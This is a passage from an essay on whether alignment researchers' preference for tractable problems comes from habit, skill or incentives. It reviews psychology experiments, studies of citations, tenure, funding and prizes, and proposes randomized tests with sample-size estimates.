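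Raters who don't know the study's purpose should judge the two projects about equally valuable. Otherwise, a fellow who abandons hard problems may only have learned that hers was a poor one. Fellows must also be free to choose what they work on afterwards, so an extension that pays only for continuing the same project would spoil the test. A hard first project could make fellows either more or less likely to prefer tractable problems later. A fellow who spends three months on a hard problem and gets nowhere might conclude, as Alice did in Wentworth's story, that she should do something else.

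### How many people it would take

The number of people needed depends mostly on the size of the difference one hopes to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares choosing a tractable problem after each kind of first project, the usual approximation for the number in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits to 5% the risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size if it exists. The square of their sum is about 7.85.

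If 80% of fellows with tractable first projects choose a tractable problem next, compared with 60% of the others, the study needs about 80 people in each group. The two groups' variances sum to 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, and the squared difference between the shares is 0.04. Halving the difference, to 75% against 65%, roughly quadruples the number needed, to about 325 in each group, because the sum of the variances hardly changes but the squared difference falls to 0.01.

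Two cohorts of 100 would be enough to detect the larger difference if four in five fellows agreed to have their project assigned by coin toss and everyone did the project they were assigned. If a quarter of each group did the other kind of project instead, the shares would be 75% and 65%, and each group would need about 325 people. The total of 650 is more than five intakes the size of MATS's in summer 2026.

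Waiting also means the study needs more people. In the invented habit field, with shares of 90% and 40%, about 11 people per group would be enough at the first free choice. By the second, the difference has halved and the study needs about 46 per group, and by the third it needs about 180. Fortunately, fellows make their first free choice within months of finishing, long before the results Kidd cares most about appear.

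A cutoff design needs more people than admission by coin toss because it has to separate the effect of admission from the effect of having a higher score. If scores are spread evenly near the cutoff and the outcome follows a straight line on each side, it needs four times as many. Detecting a difference between 80% and 60% then takes about 320 people on each side, and detecting one between 75% and 65% takes about 1,300, all with scores close to the cutoff. If crossing the cutoff raises the chance of admission by only 50 percentage points, a 20-point effect of admission shows up as a 10-point jump, so detecting it also takes about 1,300 people on each side.

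No single programme has that many people near its cutoff, so Thomas-Walters suggested pooling data from several, and cited an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish research programmes in 2026. Investigators would learn less about any one programme from pooled data, and they would have to assume that a few points on one programme's scale mean much the same as a few points on another's. But a study that is too small will probably find no effect even if early training matters. As one participant in the debate pointed out, failing to find an effect isn't evidence that a programme doesn't work. To show that first projects make little difference, the investigators would have to state in advance the largest difference they would count as small, perhaps 5 points, and recruit enough people to rule out anything larger.

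## Telling a habit from a skill

If a coin-toss trial shows that fellows' first projects affect what they choose later, we still won't know how. A fellow who has spent three months on a tractable problem may look for more of the same out of habit, or she may have become better at such problems and be right to stay with them.

Suppose a researcher is choosing between problem T, worth 1, and problem H, worth 10. Before training, she has a 50% chance of solving T and a 6% chance of solving H, so H has the higher expected value, 0.6 against 0.5. If training raises her chance of solving T to 70%, she should switch to T. If training changes neither chance but she picks T anyway, and neither her beliefs nor her job prospects explain why, she has a habit. She picks T after training in both cases, so a record of her choices wouldn't distinguish them.

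She is right to pick T given what she can do now, but her choice may still reflect a bad decision by her mentor about what to teach her. If different training could have raised her chance of success on H to 12%, her work would now be worth 1.2 in expectation instead of 0.7.

### Fixation on a familiar method

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out amounts of water with three jars. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes a problem with jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour off 21 units, and then pour off 3 units twice. After five problems that could all be solved by the same method, Luchins gave participants two that also had a shorter solution. For example, with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, the long method still works, but filling the 23-unit jar and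 pouring off 3 is quicker.

In an experiment by Luchins, over 80% of participants who had worked through five introductory problems then missed a shorter method, according to *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008). Luchins then set a problem that only the shorter method could solve, and 64% failed it. In a control group that had skipped the introductory problems, only 5% failed. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

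Solving five jar problems doesn't make anyone an expert, so Bilalić and colleagues tested strong chess players. They showed the players a position with two ways to win and asked for the shortest. One was the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence every good player knows, in which a knight attacks a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The other was less familiar and took three moves. All the players soon found the smothered mate and then said they were looking for something shorter. Those who didn't find the shorter win saw the position again with one piece moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this second version.

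In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report the share of each group that found the three-move win and give playing strength in standard deviations above the average player.

| Group | Strength | Familiar win available | Familiar win removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | +5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | +4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | +3 | 0% | 100% |
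| Class A players | +2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B players | +1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C players | average | not tested | 0% |

When the smothered mate was available, the experts did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker did when it wasn't. Players that much weaker would almost never beat them in a game. The strongest experts were the least affected, so expertise both causes fixation and protects against it.

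The last column is the most useful for telling habit from skill. Every expert found the shorter win once the familiar one was removed, so those who had missed it already had the skill to find it.

In a second experiment, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, tracked the eye movements of another group of Candidate Masters. The players said they were looking for a better solution, but they kept looking at the squares involved in the solution they had already found. The effect persisted in a second version of the problem, where that solution no longer worked. Players who had first seen the version with both solutions took 78 seconds to solve the second version, while comparable players who began with the second version took 37.

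Fixation on familiar answers has limits. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, compared familiar moves that were good but not the best with familiar moves that were blunders. Players who chose a good familiar move kept looking at it throughout. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their eyes gradually moved elsewhere. Fixation is therefore most dangerous when the familiar answer works fairly well. Tractable research problems are often like that, because they yield real results and give the researcher no obvious reason to look elsewhere.

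Still, these experiments test how people choose a method for solving a given problem over a few minutes, while critics of alignment research worry about how people choose problems over years. The experimenters picked the problem, knew the best answer and could tell each player whether he had found it. A researcher choosing a topic has months to think and colleagues to consult, but nobody can tell her which choice was best.

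Fixation on a method also need not lead to easy problems. An interpretability researcher who always reaches for sparse coding may apply it badly to a very hard question. Her fixation pushes her towards tractable problems only if she picks problems to suit the method. The fixation also may not last long. Bilalić and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment by Pertti Saariluoma, in which 10 of 12 chess players missed two shorter solutions because they had been practising a longer one. After a few practice problems with one of the shorter solutions, they found that one but still missed the other, so one fixation had replaced another.

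### What it costs to change subject

If researchers do much worse work outside their own area, many of those who stay put are making a reasonable choice. Hill, Yin and colleagues measured this drop in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science* (2021). *Nature* published a later version in 2025 as *The pivot penalty in research*.

They measure how far a paper departs from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals it cites with the journals the author cited before. Each set of references becomes a list of shares, and the distance is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists:

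distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A paper scores 0 if it cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if it cites none of them. Suppose a researcher used to take half her references from journal A and half from journal B, and now takes half from B and half from C. The overlap, a · b, is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each list has a length of √0.5, so the product of the lengths is 0.5 and the distance is 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

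Researchers' new work tends to get steeply fewer citations the further it is from their earlier work. Hill and colleagues call this the pivot penalty and find it across nearly all of science.

A researcher may change subject because her old work was going badly, in which case the move didn't lower her impact. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at outside events that led researchers to change subject. When a journal retracts a paper, scientists who had built on it may have to move to other work, though the mistake wasn't theirs. The COVID-19 pandemic instead drew people from many fields towards a new subject. The penalty appeared in both cases, so it isn't only a sign that struggling researchers move more.

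This supports the skill account. If someone trained on H would have an 8% chance of solving it, and a newcomer from a distant area has half that chance, the newcomer's work on H is worth 0.4. Her work on T is worth 0.5, so she should stay with T, and habit isn't needed to explain why she does.

Citations, however, also depend on readers in the new field, who may not know the newcomer, may not find her paper, or may distrust outsiders. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants for doctoral places, who had hardly any reputation to lose, faced a penalty if they wanted to change discipline. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the penalty. A letter doesn't change what an applicant can do, which suggests that much of the penalty comes from how evaluators see outsiders. But applicants who can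 get such a letter may also be better prepared, perhaps because they have worked with the person who wrote it.

The same study gives some support to the evaluators' judgment. Applicants who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to produce exceptional work. Poor preparation would explain this, but so would getting less help from the department.

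*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a published referee's report, suggests other explanations for the citation results, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. An investigator could reduce this problem by asking specialists to rate papers without seeing the authors' names. If the specialists rated newcomers' papers as highly as those of established researchers, the newcomers' low citations would reflect how the field receives outsiders. However, the specialists would still favour work that looked like their own.

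Even if the penalty were due entirely to skill, it would not justify every decision to stay. If the newcomer's chance of success on H falls from 16% to 8%, she loses half her effectiveness but should still choose H. Distance is also different from difficulty, since a researcher can move from one easy problem to another in a remote field, or take up a much harder question that uses the same literature.

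### Ageing scientists and familiar references

A 2026 article in *Science* by Haochuan Cui, James Evans of the University of Chicago and two colleagues seems to show the effect of habit. They studied 12.5 million scholars who published between 1960 and 2020 (Steimer, 2026, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*). The average age of the work a scientist cites rises by about one month with each year of their career, which the researchers call the nostalgia effect.

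If a scientist cited exactly the same papers every year, the average age of their references would rise by twelve months a year. A rise of only one month a year means that scientists keep renewing their references and fall behind slowly. An earlier paper, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), found that the average rose from eight to twelve years over a forty-year career. It also found that the work a scientist cites most often tends to date from just before their own first paper.

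That last result is consistent with a habit formed in training, but also with a skill, since those papers may contain the methods the scientist still uses. Mathematicians cite the oldest work, about thirteen years old on average, and their references age fastest. Cui and colleagues explain that methods of proof change less than other fields' methods, so old work keeps its value. A mathematician who relies on it may be making good use of what she knows.

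Incentives can explain part of the pattern too. Scientists' references age faster if their most cited paper came in the first five years of their career than if it came after year twenty. Cui and colleagues suggest that early success gives people a reputation to manage and opportunities to continue with the same topic. Evans compares these scientists to musicians whose fans want to hear the old hits. Some senior scientists also have less time to read because they run laboratories and sit on committees.

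The best hint of habit is that scientists who change institution, take up new topics or work with younger co-authors cite newer work than those who don't. This fits habit because a habit depends on its surroundings and may weaken in a new place, whereas people keep their skills when they move. But new colleagues also teach newcomers things, and people who choose to move may have been more open to new ideas from the start. Cui and colleagues say they cannot identify the causes. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) similarly found that scientists who kept entering new fields stayed innovative throughout their careers, while specialists declined. It treats how people explore as a persistent difference between scientists, so the result could reflect selection as easily as an effect of moving.

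The *Science* article's most noticed claim, that older scientists are less "disruptive", is weaker evidence. It relies on an index that compares how many later papers cite a study alone with how many cite it together with the work it built on. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper cited only three times can score well if two of the citing papers don't cite its sources. In the data behind the article, 57.5% of papers from Iraq had a positive score, compared with 26.9% from China. Larrègue and Gingras conclude that the index measures how people cite rather than how original their work is. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) also re-examines the finding on age and suggests that it mostly reflects something other than the capacity for foundational work.

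They also doubt a test based on the end of mandatory retirement for American academics in 1994. American papers then began to cite older work than British ones, but the difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years.

Little of this applies to alignment. If a researcher's references get one month older with each year in the field, a decade would add only ten months. Old references also don't imply easy problems. A theorist who still cites the agent foundations papers of ten years ago may still be working on a hard problem while everyone around her moves to easier ones.

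### Carol and the puzzle workshop

Carol, the newcomer in Wentworth's essay who drops a hard problem within seconds, has found no solution, whereas the chess players could not see past one they had found. She is more like the participants in the jar experiment who declared the last problem insoluble because they were still thinking of a method that didn't work there. Perhaps Carol sees no way forward because every method she knows relies on accurate sensors.

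If so, she might do better with a version of the problem that ruled out sensors from the start, just as the chess players did once the smothered mate was gone. On the skill account, she would still see no way to attack the problem until she had learned more. Wentworth's observations favour the skill account. He says in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, saw ways to attack the problems and so did not seem likely to flinch. He has also tried to train people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. These are one person's impressions, and the approaches people saw may not work.

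The workshop he cites as evidence for Carol's behaviour shows how different the two can be. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*, the organiser's account, describes individual sessions with three fairly young alignment researchers. Each tried to solve a level of the puzzle game Baba Is You by writing a complete plan, with a probability for each step, before making a move. Players normally learn how a level works by experimenting.

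All three said their level looked basically impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, then gave that assumption about a 70% chance of being true. After the first plan failed, each person tried two more doubtful assumptions, again giving each about 70%, though one of them lowered his estimate to 60% at some point. All nine predictions were wrong. If the estimates had been accurate and the attempts independent, nine failures in a row would happen about once in 40,000 times. The attempts weren't independent, since each person was working on one level and could carry a misunderstanding from one plan to the next, but the estimates were clearly too high.

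The account only partly supports Wentworth's remark that the behaviour appeared very reliably. A similar exercise with another group of young people gave similar results, but a later group, which included more experienced AI safety people and several pessimists, did better. One member made a correct plan at the first attempt. Another failed but had given a suitably low estimate of success, and a third made three attempts, giving each about a 50% chance.

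The three researchers did assume away the hard part, as Carol may do when she adds a simplifying assumption. But they didn't switch to an easier level, and they kept trying after each failure. They also had some excuse. The level was designed to be solvable, so if every other route seemed closed, a doubtful assumption was more likely to be true than it looked. Nobody can guarantee that an alignment problem is solvable.

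It is hard to attribute any of this to a habit from alignment research, since two of the three were new to the game and the other young group made the same mistake. The later group may have done better because of experience or because more cautious people took part. The organiser notes that puzzles are more counterintuitive than most real problems, but they are also clearer, and you know when you have solved one.

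Another passage in the account is closer to streetlighting. The organiser had often spent a long time on parts of a puzzle that were easy to manipulate before finding that they were irrelevant to the solution. On one physics problem, several approaches felt productive but led to the wrong answer. The organiser's experience resembles that of Wentworth's Bob, who has results to show and feels that he is making progress. This can happen without a habit or a lack of skill, because anyone may feel that they are making progress when they are not.

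### Observations that would favour habit

The clearest sign of habit would be a preference that persists after a researcher has learned to do other work. Suppose a researcher who has always worked on benchmarks gets a year of paid training in theory, followed by secure funding for any topic. Raters who don't know her history compare her theoretical work with that of experienced theorists. If her chance on H has risen from 4% to 8% while her chance on T is still 50%, the skill account predicts that she will switch. If she agrees that H is worth more but stays with T, habit is more likely. People who volunteer for such training probably want to change already, so the programme should choose among them by lottery and compare those who got the training with those who didn't. A year may also be too short, and if she is still much worse at theory than at benchmarks, we can't infer anything about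 habit from her decision to stay.

Investigators could also look at choices outside a researcher's expertise, where her skills give her no advantage. They might ask fellows whose first projects were assigned by coin toss to divide an imaginary budget among problems in ecology, with specialists doing the work. The descriptions would state how much each solution would matter and how likely the specialists were to find it. If fellows who had started on tractable problems gave more to projects with quick results than the other fellows did, they would have picked up a general leaning towards such projects. If both groups divided the money the same way, skill would be a more likely explanation, although a habit tied to alignment research might not show up in choices about ecology.

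An easier test is to prompt researchers to think of neglected questions. Before choosing their next project, a randomly chosen half of the group would each list five important questions that almost nobody is working on, and the other half would each list five in their usual area. Writing a list doesn't teach a new skill, so if the first half then chose neglected questions more often, a lack of attention must have been part of the reason they hadn't before. That half might also be trying to please the investigator, so the study should record what they are working on six months later. If the prompt made no difference, habit could still be the cause, since most of the chess players missed the shorter win even though they knew they were supposed to find it.

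Taking the familiar solution away worked in chess, and a funder could do something similar by offering a year's grant on condition that the researcher leaves her usual topic and method alone. If blind raters judged the new work as valuable as her usual work, she had more ability than her earlier choices suggested. If they judged it much worse, she probably had good reason to stay where she was, though practice might close part of the gap. A good result wouldn't by itself prove that her earlier choices came from habit, because she might have avoided the work for the sake of her career. The investigator would need to see what she chose afterwards, with money available on equal terms for either kind of problem.

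All these tests work better early in a career. Someone who keeps choosing tractable problems out of habit also gets better at them. After ten years she may have a 90% chance of solving T and almost no chance of solving H. Choosing T would then be sensible, even though habit had led her to it.

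## Testing for incentives: changing the reward while the researcher stays the same

A researcher's habits and skills change slowly, but a funder can change the terms of a grant in a day. If current rewards keep her on tractable problems, changing those rewards should change which problems she chooses, without any retraining. In the invented incentive field, ending the reward for legible results cut the number of researchers choosing tractable problems from 80 to 65 out of 100, and nobody left or joined.

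Researchers should also respond soon after the reward changes, but the response will show up later in their papers than in their choice of projects. Suppose every project takes two years, half the field starts a new one each January, and papers appear when a project ends. If the reward ends one January, the people choosing projects that month switch at once, but their papers take two years to appear. Real projects vary in length, so a sudden change in what people choose could look like a gradual change in what they publish. Proposals and start dates are therefore better evidence than papers.

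### Why a failed project looks like idleness

Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, offer a mathematical explanation of why scientists might reward one another for safe work even though they all want bolder science. Outsiders see a scientist's results, but not how hard she worked or how risky her project was. If she has no results, she may have been unlucky with a difficult project, or she may have done very little.

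For example, a researcher can choose between a safe project, with a 90% chance of an ordinary result worth 1, and a risky one, with a 30% chance of a major result worth 5. The safe project produces 0.9 on average and the risky one 1.5. Either takes work, which lowers her satisfaction by 1 unit. Her satisfaction from pay is the square root of the amount, so she needs four times the pay to be twice as satisfied, and she prefers a certain income to an uncertain one with the same average. The table gives her average satisfaction after subtracting what she loses by working.

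| What the funder pays | No work | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 whatever happens | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 for any published result | 0 | 1.7 | −0.1 |
| 9 for an ordinary result, 100 for a major one | 0 | 1.7 | 2 |

With guaranteed pay, the researcher has no reason to work. Paying for publication gets her to work, but on the safe project. To make the risky project as attractive as the safe one, the funder must pay at least 81 for a major result. That is nine times what the safe project's result pays, although a major result is worth only five times as much. If pay were proportional to value, a major result would pay 45, and the risky project would be worth only 1.0 to her.

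A funder with that budget could still get her to take the risky project by paying nothing for ordinary results, but she would then get 1.0 instead of 1.7. Researchers who set their own rules would reject this arrangement. Gross and Bergstrom argue that academic scientists largely set their own rules, through hiring, tenure and prestige.

In their model, a scientist chooses a level of risk r and a level of effort e, each between 0 and 1. One version has these formulas:

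chance of a publishable result = e × (1 − r)

average value of a publishable result = r

average value produced = e × r × (1 − r)

Scientists working at full effort produce the most when r is 0.5, averaging 0.25. If everyone could see risk and effort, the community would ask for that risk and full effort, and pay each scientist the same whether or not the project succeeded. When both are hidden, the reward scheme that suits scientists best leads them to take less risk and work less hard. Gross and Bergstrom calculate that they produce about 0.203 under this scheme, or 19% less.

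In the model, scientists play safe because the community can't see how hard they work. If it could see effort but not risk, it could protect hard-working scientists from bad luck, and they would have no reason to avoid risky projects. The model therefore seems to fit an alignment researcher on a grant from a distant funder better than one whose manager sees her work every day. But even a manager may reward reputation, and Gross and Bergstrom think that academic supervisors mostly do.

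In the model, all scientists are alike and each has one project. Gross and Bergstrom prove their result only for the case where effort affects the chance of publication but not the value of what is published. They support the more realistic case with a numerical example. In *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, Curry questions the common assumption that scientists who take greater risks are more likely to make important discoveries. The model also assumes that scientists respond to rewards, so we need other evidence of whether they do.

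### Professors before and after tenure

Getting tenure is one of the largest changes in reward a researcher can experience. An American assistant professor has a fixed period to build a record, after which the university either gives her a permanent post or lets her go. If the deadline makes professors choose safe topics, they should choose riskier ones once they have tenure.

*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 faculty members at American universities who received tenure between 2012 and 2015. It covered 15 disciplines and the five years before and after tenure. Publication rates rose steeply and typically peaked in the year before tenure. They then stayed near the peak in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry, but fell in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science.

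Age doesn't explain the break, because it came at tenure whether people were six or fourteen years past their doctorate. Individuals' publication rates also converged as tenure approached and diverged afterwards. A shared deadline would have this effect if it pushed slower researchers to catch up.

Tripodi and colleagues compared the professors with four other groups. Three were made up of people who had graduated from similar doctoral programmes in the same years. One of these groups had not received tenure by the end of the study, one had moved to Europe, and one had joined American government organisations such as national laboratories. The fourth group was faculty at two large universities whose posts did not lead to tenure. Output changed smoothly in all four groups. Tripodi and colleagues warn that the comparisons do not establish cause, partly because people who enter the tenure track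 are a selected group. But the break in the professors' output follows the date of tenure so closely that the deadline probably affects how much they publish.

The evidence on what professors work on is less clear. Tripodi and colleagues grouped each professor's papers into topics by their shared references. In the five years after tenure, about two thirds of the professors took up at least one new topic and about a third dropped one, while nearly all kept at least one old topic. To conclude that tenure encouraged them to explore, we would need to know how often they took up new topics before it. Suppose tenure has no effect, and a professor has a 20% chance of starting a new topic in any year of her career. Her chance of starting at least one in the five years after tenure is still 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

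Tripodi and colleagues also measured novelty relative to the whole of science, counting a paper as novel if it cited unusual combinations of journals. The share of novel papers tended to rise, and professors' most novel paper tended to come after tenure. The rise remained when they compared papers only with others from the same subfield and year, so a general trend in publishing doesn't explain it. Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025), an article from the business school where some of the team work, says professors "almost always" published their most novel article after tenure, a stronger claim than the study's.

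But there was no obvious sharp change in novelty at tenure. The same people's output did change sharply then, so if job security had also changed the direction of their research, we might expect a similar change in novelty. A gradual rise in novelty could just as easily come from growing experience or a wider circle of collaborators.

The missing break weakens the case for incentives without refuting it. A new line of research may take one to five years to produce a paper, so a sudden change of direction would look gradual in the publication record. Some professors may also start their bolder projects early because they feel sure of tenure. Grant applications would help because they show what people planned to do and when.

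As professors' work became more novel after tenure, a smaller share of their papers were hits, which Tripodi and colleagues defined as the 5% most cited in their subfield and year. This could mean that professors were taking more risks, but it could also result from how universities choose people for tenure. Suppose every researcher has a 20% chance of a hit in any five years, and a university gives tenure only to those who had one in the past five. All of them had a hit in the five years before tenure, but only 20% will have one in the next five, even though their work hasn't changed.

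About 5,000 of the professors started a new topic after tenure. Their papers on new topics were more likely to be hits than their later papers on old ones. Perhaps the old topics were running out of good questions, which would be a sensible reason to move with or without tenure.

### The same fall in hits, read the other way

*Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?* (Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep, 2018) studied academics who had passed through the top 50 economics and finance departments between 1996 and 2014. The main analysis covers 980 of them, from five years before tenure to ten years after.

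Their annual number of publications fell by about 30% in the first two years after tenure and by another 15% over the next eight. The number of "homeruns", papers among the 10% most cited of their year, fell by 30% and then by another 35%. The number of papers in the bottom 10% rose by 35% from the second year to the tenth.

How departments choose people for tenure may explain much of the early drop, as in the example of the university that rewards a hit. It explains the later decline less convincingly, because papers that helped someone get tenure would mostly have appeared by then. Brogaard and colleagues also doubt that committee work is the cause, since a busy professor would presumably drop her weakest projects first, but the number of barely cited papers went up. They conclude that economists take fewer risks after tenure.

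Tripodi and colleagues, by contrast, see falling hit rates and rising novelty as signs of more risk. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, riskier projects fail more often, but their published results are worth more on average. A falling share of hits among published papers doesn't fit that pattern, though unusual work may take longer to be cited. Brogaard and colleagues therefore looked separately at papers with at least ten years to collect citations, and found the same decline.

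Looking at topics directly is more useful. Brogaard and colleagues checked whether economists with tenure were more likely to publish in an area new to them, such as labour economics or finance. They compared each person before and after tenure, and estimated that the chance of a paper being in a new area rose by 0.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 3. So tenure made little difference to how often these economists changed area. But the areas are broad, so someone could take up a much harder question without leaving labour economics.

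This doesn't contradict the finding that two thirds of professors take up a new topic after tenure. People who start new topics at a steady rate throughout their careers would produce both results.

### Funding that tolerates early failure

A more direct test compares scientists whose funders reward different things. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) made this comparison among American biomedical researchers. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large non-profit funder, chooses people rather than projects. It typically supports them for five years at a time and encourages them to change course if an idea fails. Standard grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) last three to five years, pay for a specified project, and are hard to renew without results.

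The institute seems to follow its stated policy of tolerating early failure. It ended support for about 16% of scientists at the first review and 28% of the rest at the second. Performance in the previous term predicted renewal at the second review but not at the first.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes who depended on other funders, especially the NIH. They excluded 49 people who had no good match in the other group, then weighted the rest to make the groups similar in their earlier records, funding and type of laboratory. With these adjustments, the institute's scientists went on to publish 39% more papers than the prize winners. They also published 55% more papers in the top 5% by citations, and nearly twice as many in the top 1%.

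They also published 35% more papers that did worse than their least successful earlier paper. We would expect both more hits and more flops from people taking bigger risks. The flops are harder to explain if the institute simply picked the best scientists.

The scientists also changed topics more than the prize winners did. The subject keywords on their earlier and later papers overlapped about 10% less, and their keywords were newer to science. This is better evidence that rewards affect research direction than the tenure studies provide, because it compares changes in topic between people with and without the new reward. The change was modest, though, and new keywords don't necessarily mean harder questions.

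The gap also took four or five years to appear. For the first three, the two groups published at similar rates. Azoulay and colleagues asked eight current and former investigators about this. Some had waited for their first renewal before branching out, while others had been eager to start new work at once. Those who waited may have wanted proof that the institute would forgive failure. A test for incentives run a year after a change in funding could easily miss people like them.

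The main weakness is that the institute did not choose scientists at random. Its panel may have spotted people who were about to try something new anyway, which the weighting would miss. The institute also gave its scientists generous budgets, expert feedback and prestige, so we can't tell how much of the change came from these and how much from tolerance of failure. Per dollar, its scientists published no more papers than NIH-funded researchers.

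### Prizes and crowded fields

Mathematicians who win the Fields Medal, the top prize in their subject, have less need to impress anyone with their next paper. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) compared medallists with similarly brilliant contenders who didn't win. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award. After that, the winners published less and began studying unfamiliar topics. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, this experimenting accounts for about half of the fall in their output.

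The contenders are a fairly good comparison group because they had similar talent and training. The comparison suggests that people who succeeded under one set of rewards can still change direction when those rewards matter less. But a medal also brings fame and new invitations, and few researchers resemble Fields medallists. The unfamiliar topics may also have been easier or harder than the old ones. The NBER summary adds that winners receive the medal fairly young, and that other prizes may have different effects.

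The collapse of the Soviet Union changed rewards for a much wider group of mathematicians. Many Soviet mathematicians, concentrated in certain fields, moved to the United States. Borjas and Doran, in *Cognitive Mobility*, found that American mathematicians moved away from those fields. Nobody had retrained the Americans or changed their tastes, so habit can't have kept all of them in their fields. The newcomers made it harder to stand out there, which is an incentive to leave. But they also reduced what one more person could add, so someone who cared only about mathematics might have moved too.

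Everyone in these studies had already come through years of training and selection, so a positive result is more informative than a negative one. If established scientists change topics when their rewards change, current rewards must have been influencing their choices. If they don't, rewards may still have shaped the field earlier, by forming their habits or driving other people out.

### What funders favour and what researchers do about it

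Critics of research funding often show that funders prefer safe work, and assume that researchers adjust to it. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers review research on science funding and conclude that the evidence suggests a bias against risky science. They point to pressure for quick results as one cause. Gross and Bergstrom note that even funders with programmes for risky research ask applicants what their earlier grants produced.

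Ordinary procedures can have the same effect. *Choose Your Moments*, a study of peer review, points out that agencies typically rank proposals by their average score, while reviewers tend to disagree about novel ideas. Suppose five reviewers all give a familiar proposal 7 out of 10, and give an unusual one 10, 10, 8, 3 and 2. The familiar proposal wins with an average of 7 to 6.6, though two reviewers gave the unusual one full marks.

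None of this shows that researchers respond to incentives. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. As Azoulay and colleagues recount, the reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He knew that failure would end his funding, but he put almost all his effort into the third project and later shared a Nobel Prize for it. Most scientists may be more cautious, but we have to observe their choices to find out. Likewise, the career penalty reported for work on neglected genes doesn't show that researchers avoid those genes because of it.

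A complete case that incentives explain alignment researchers' preference for tractable problems must show that rewards favour legible results, and that researchers would choose other problems if rewards didn't. The commenter on Wentworth's essay who blamed short grants for keeping him chasing papers supports both claims, but only in his own case.

### Changes in alignment funding as tests

None of these studies follows alignment researchers through a change in their funding. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 could make such a study possible, because it also brought down the charitable fund that FTX had financed, which supported AI safety among other causes. Grantees lost this funding for reasons unrelated to their research.

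An investigator could compare researchers who lost FTX money with researchers on other grants. Suppose 60 researchers lost their funding and 50 of them found support elsewhere. Among those 50, the number working on tractable problems rose from 25 to 35 (50% to 70%). Among 100 researchers with other funders, it rose from 55 to 65 (55% to 65%). The share rose 20 points in the first group and 10 in the second, so the estimated effect of losing the money is 10 points.

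The second group matters because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, and many researchers may have turned to language models for that reason alone. But the researchers who had lost their grants were competing with everyone else for the remaining money. If this competition pushed the second group toward safer topics too, the estimate is too low. The estimate could also be too high, because the ten who left may have been the least willing to change topic.

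The result would also depend on what the new funders wanted. If they valued legible results as much as FTX's fund had, the loss would change how much money researchers had, but not which problems they could get funded to work on. The test would then show no effect even if incentives were very strong. The investigator would need to compare the conditions of the old and new grants.

Calls for proposals offer a different test, because they raise the reward for particular topics. Suppose a funder offers money for alignment theory, and 40 people who have always worked on benchmarks apply. It funds 20 of them, and the other 20 narrowly miss. A year later, 15 of the funded applicants are working on theory, compared with 5 of the rest. If the two groups were similar to begin with, the grants led half of the recipients to switch.

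Some of them may have changed only the title of their work. Raters who don't know about the grants could check this by comparing what each person did before and after. Even if people did move to theory, that wouldn't show that a demand for legible results had kept them away from it. They may have had no money for it before, and the new grant may itself require a paper within a year, which would push them toward the easiest theoretical questions.

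A funder could separate these explanations by changing the conditions of a grant but not the amount. It would choose its grantees as usual and offer each of them the same budget for five years. It would then assign them at random to two groups, one that has to show publishable results every year to keep the money and one that can keep it regardless. Both groups would be free to choose their topics. This would remove the main ambiguity in the comparison between the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the NIH, where the more tolerant funder was also more generous.

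If the yearly review raised the share of people choosing tractable problems from 65% to 80%, as the reward does in the invented incentive field, the funder would need about 135 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase. The funder should record what people choose at the start of each project, because papers might take four or five years to show a difference. It should also track anyone who loses the money at a yearly review, so that it doesn't mistake their removal for a change in what people choose.

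A guaranteed grant doesn't remove other rewards for legible work, such as colleagues' respect and the prospect of another job when the grant ends. If researchers with guaranteed grants choose the same problems as the group under review, those other rewards could be the reason.

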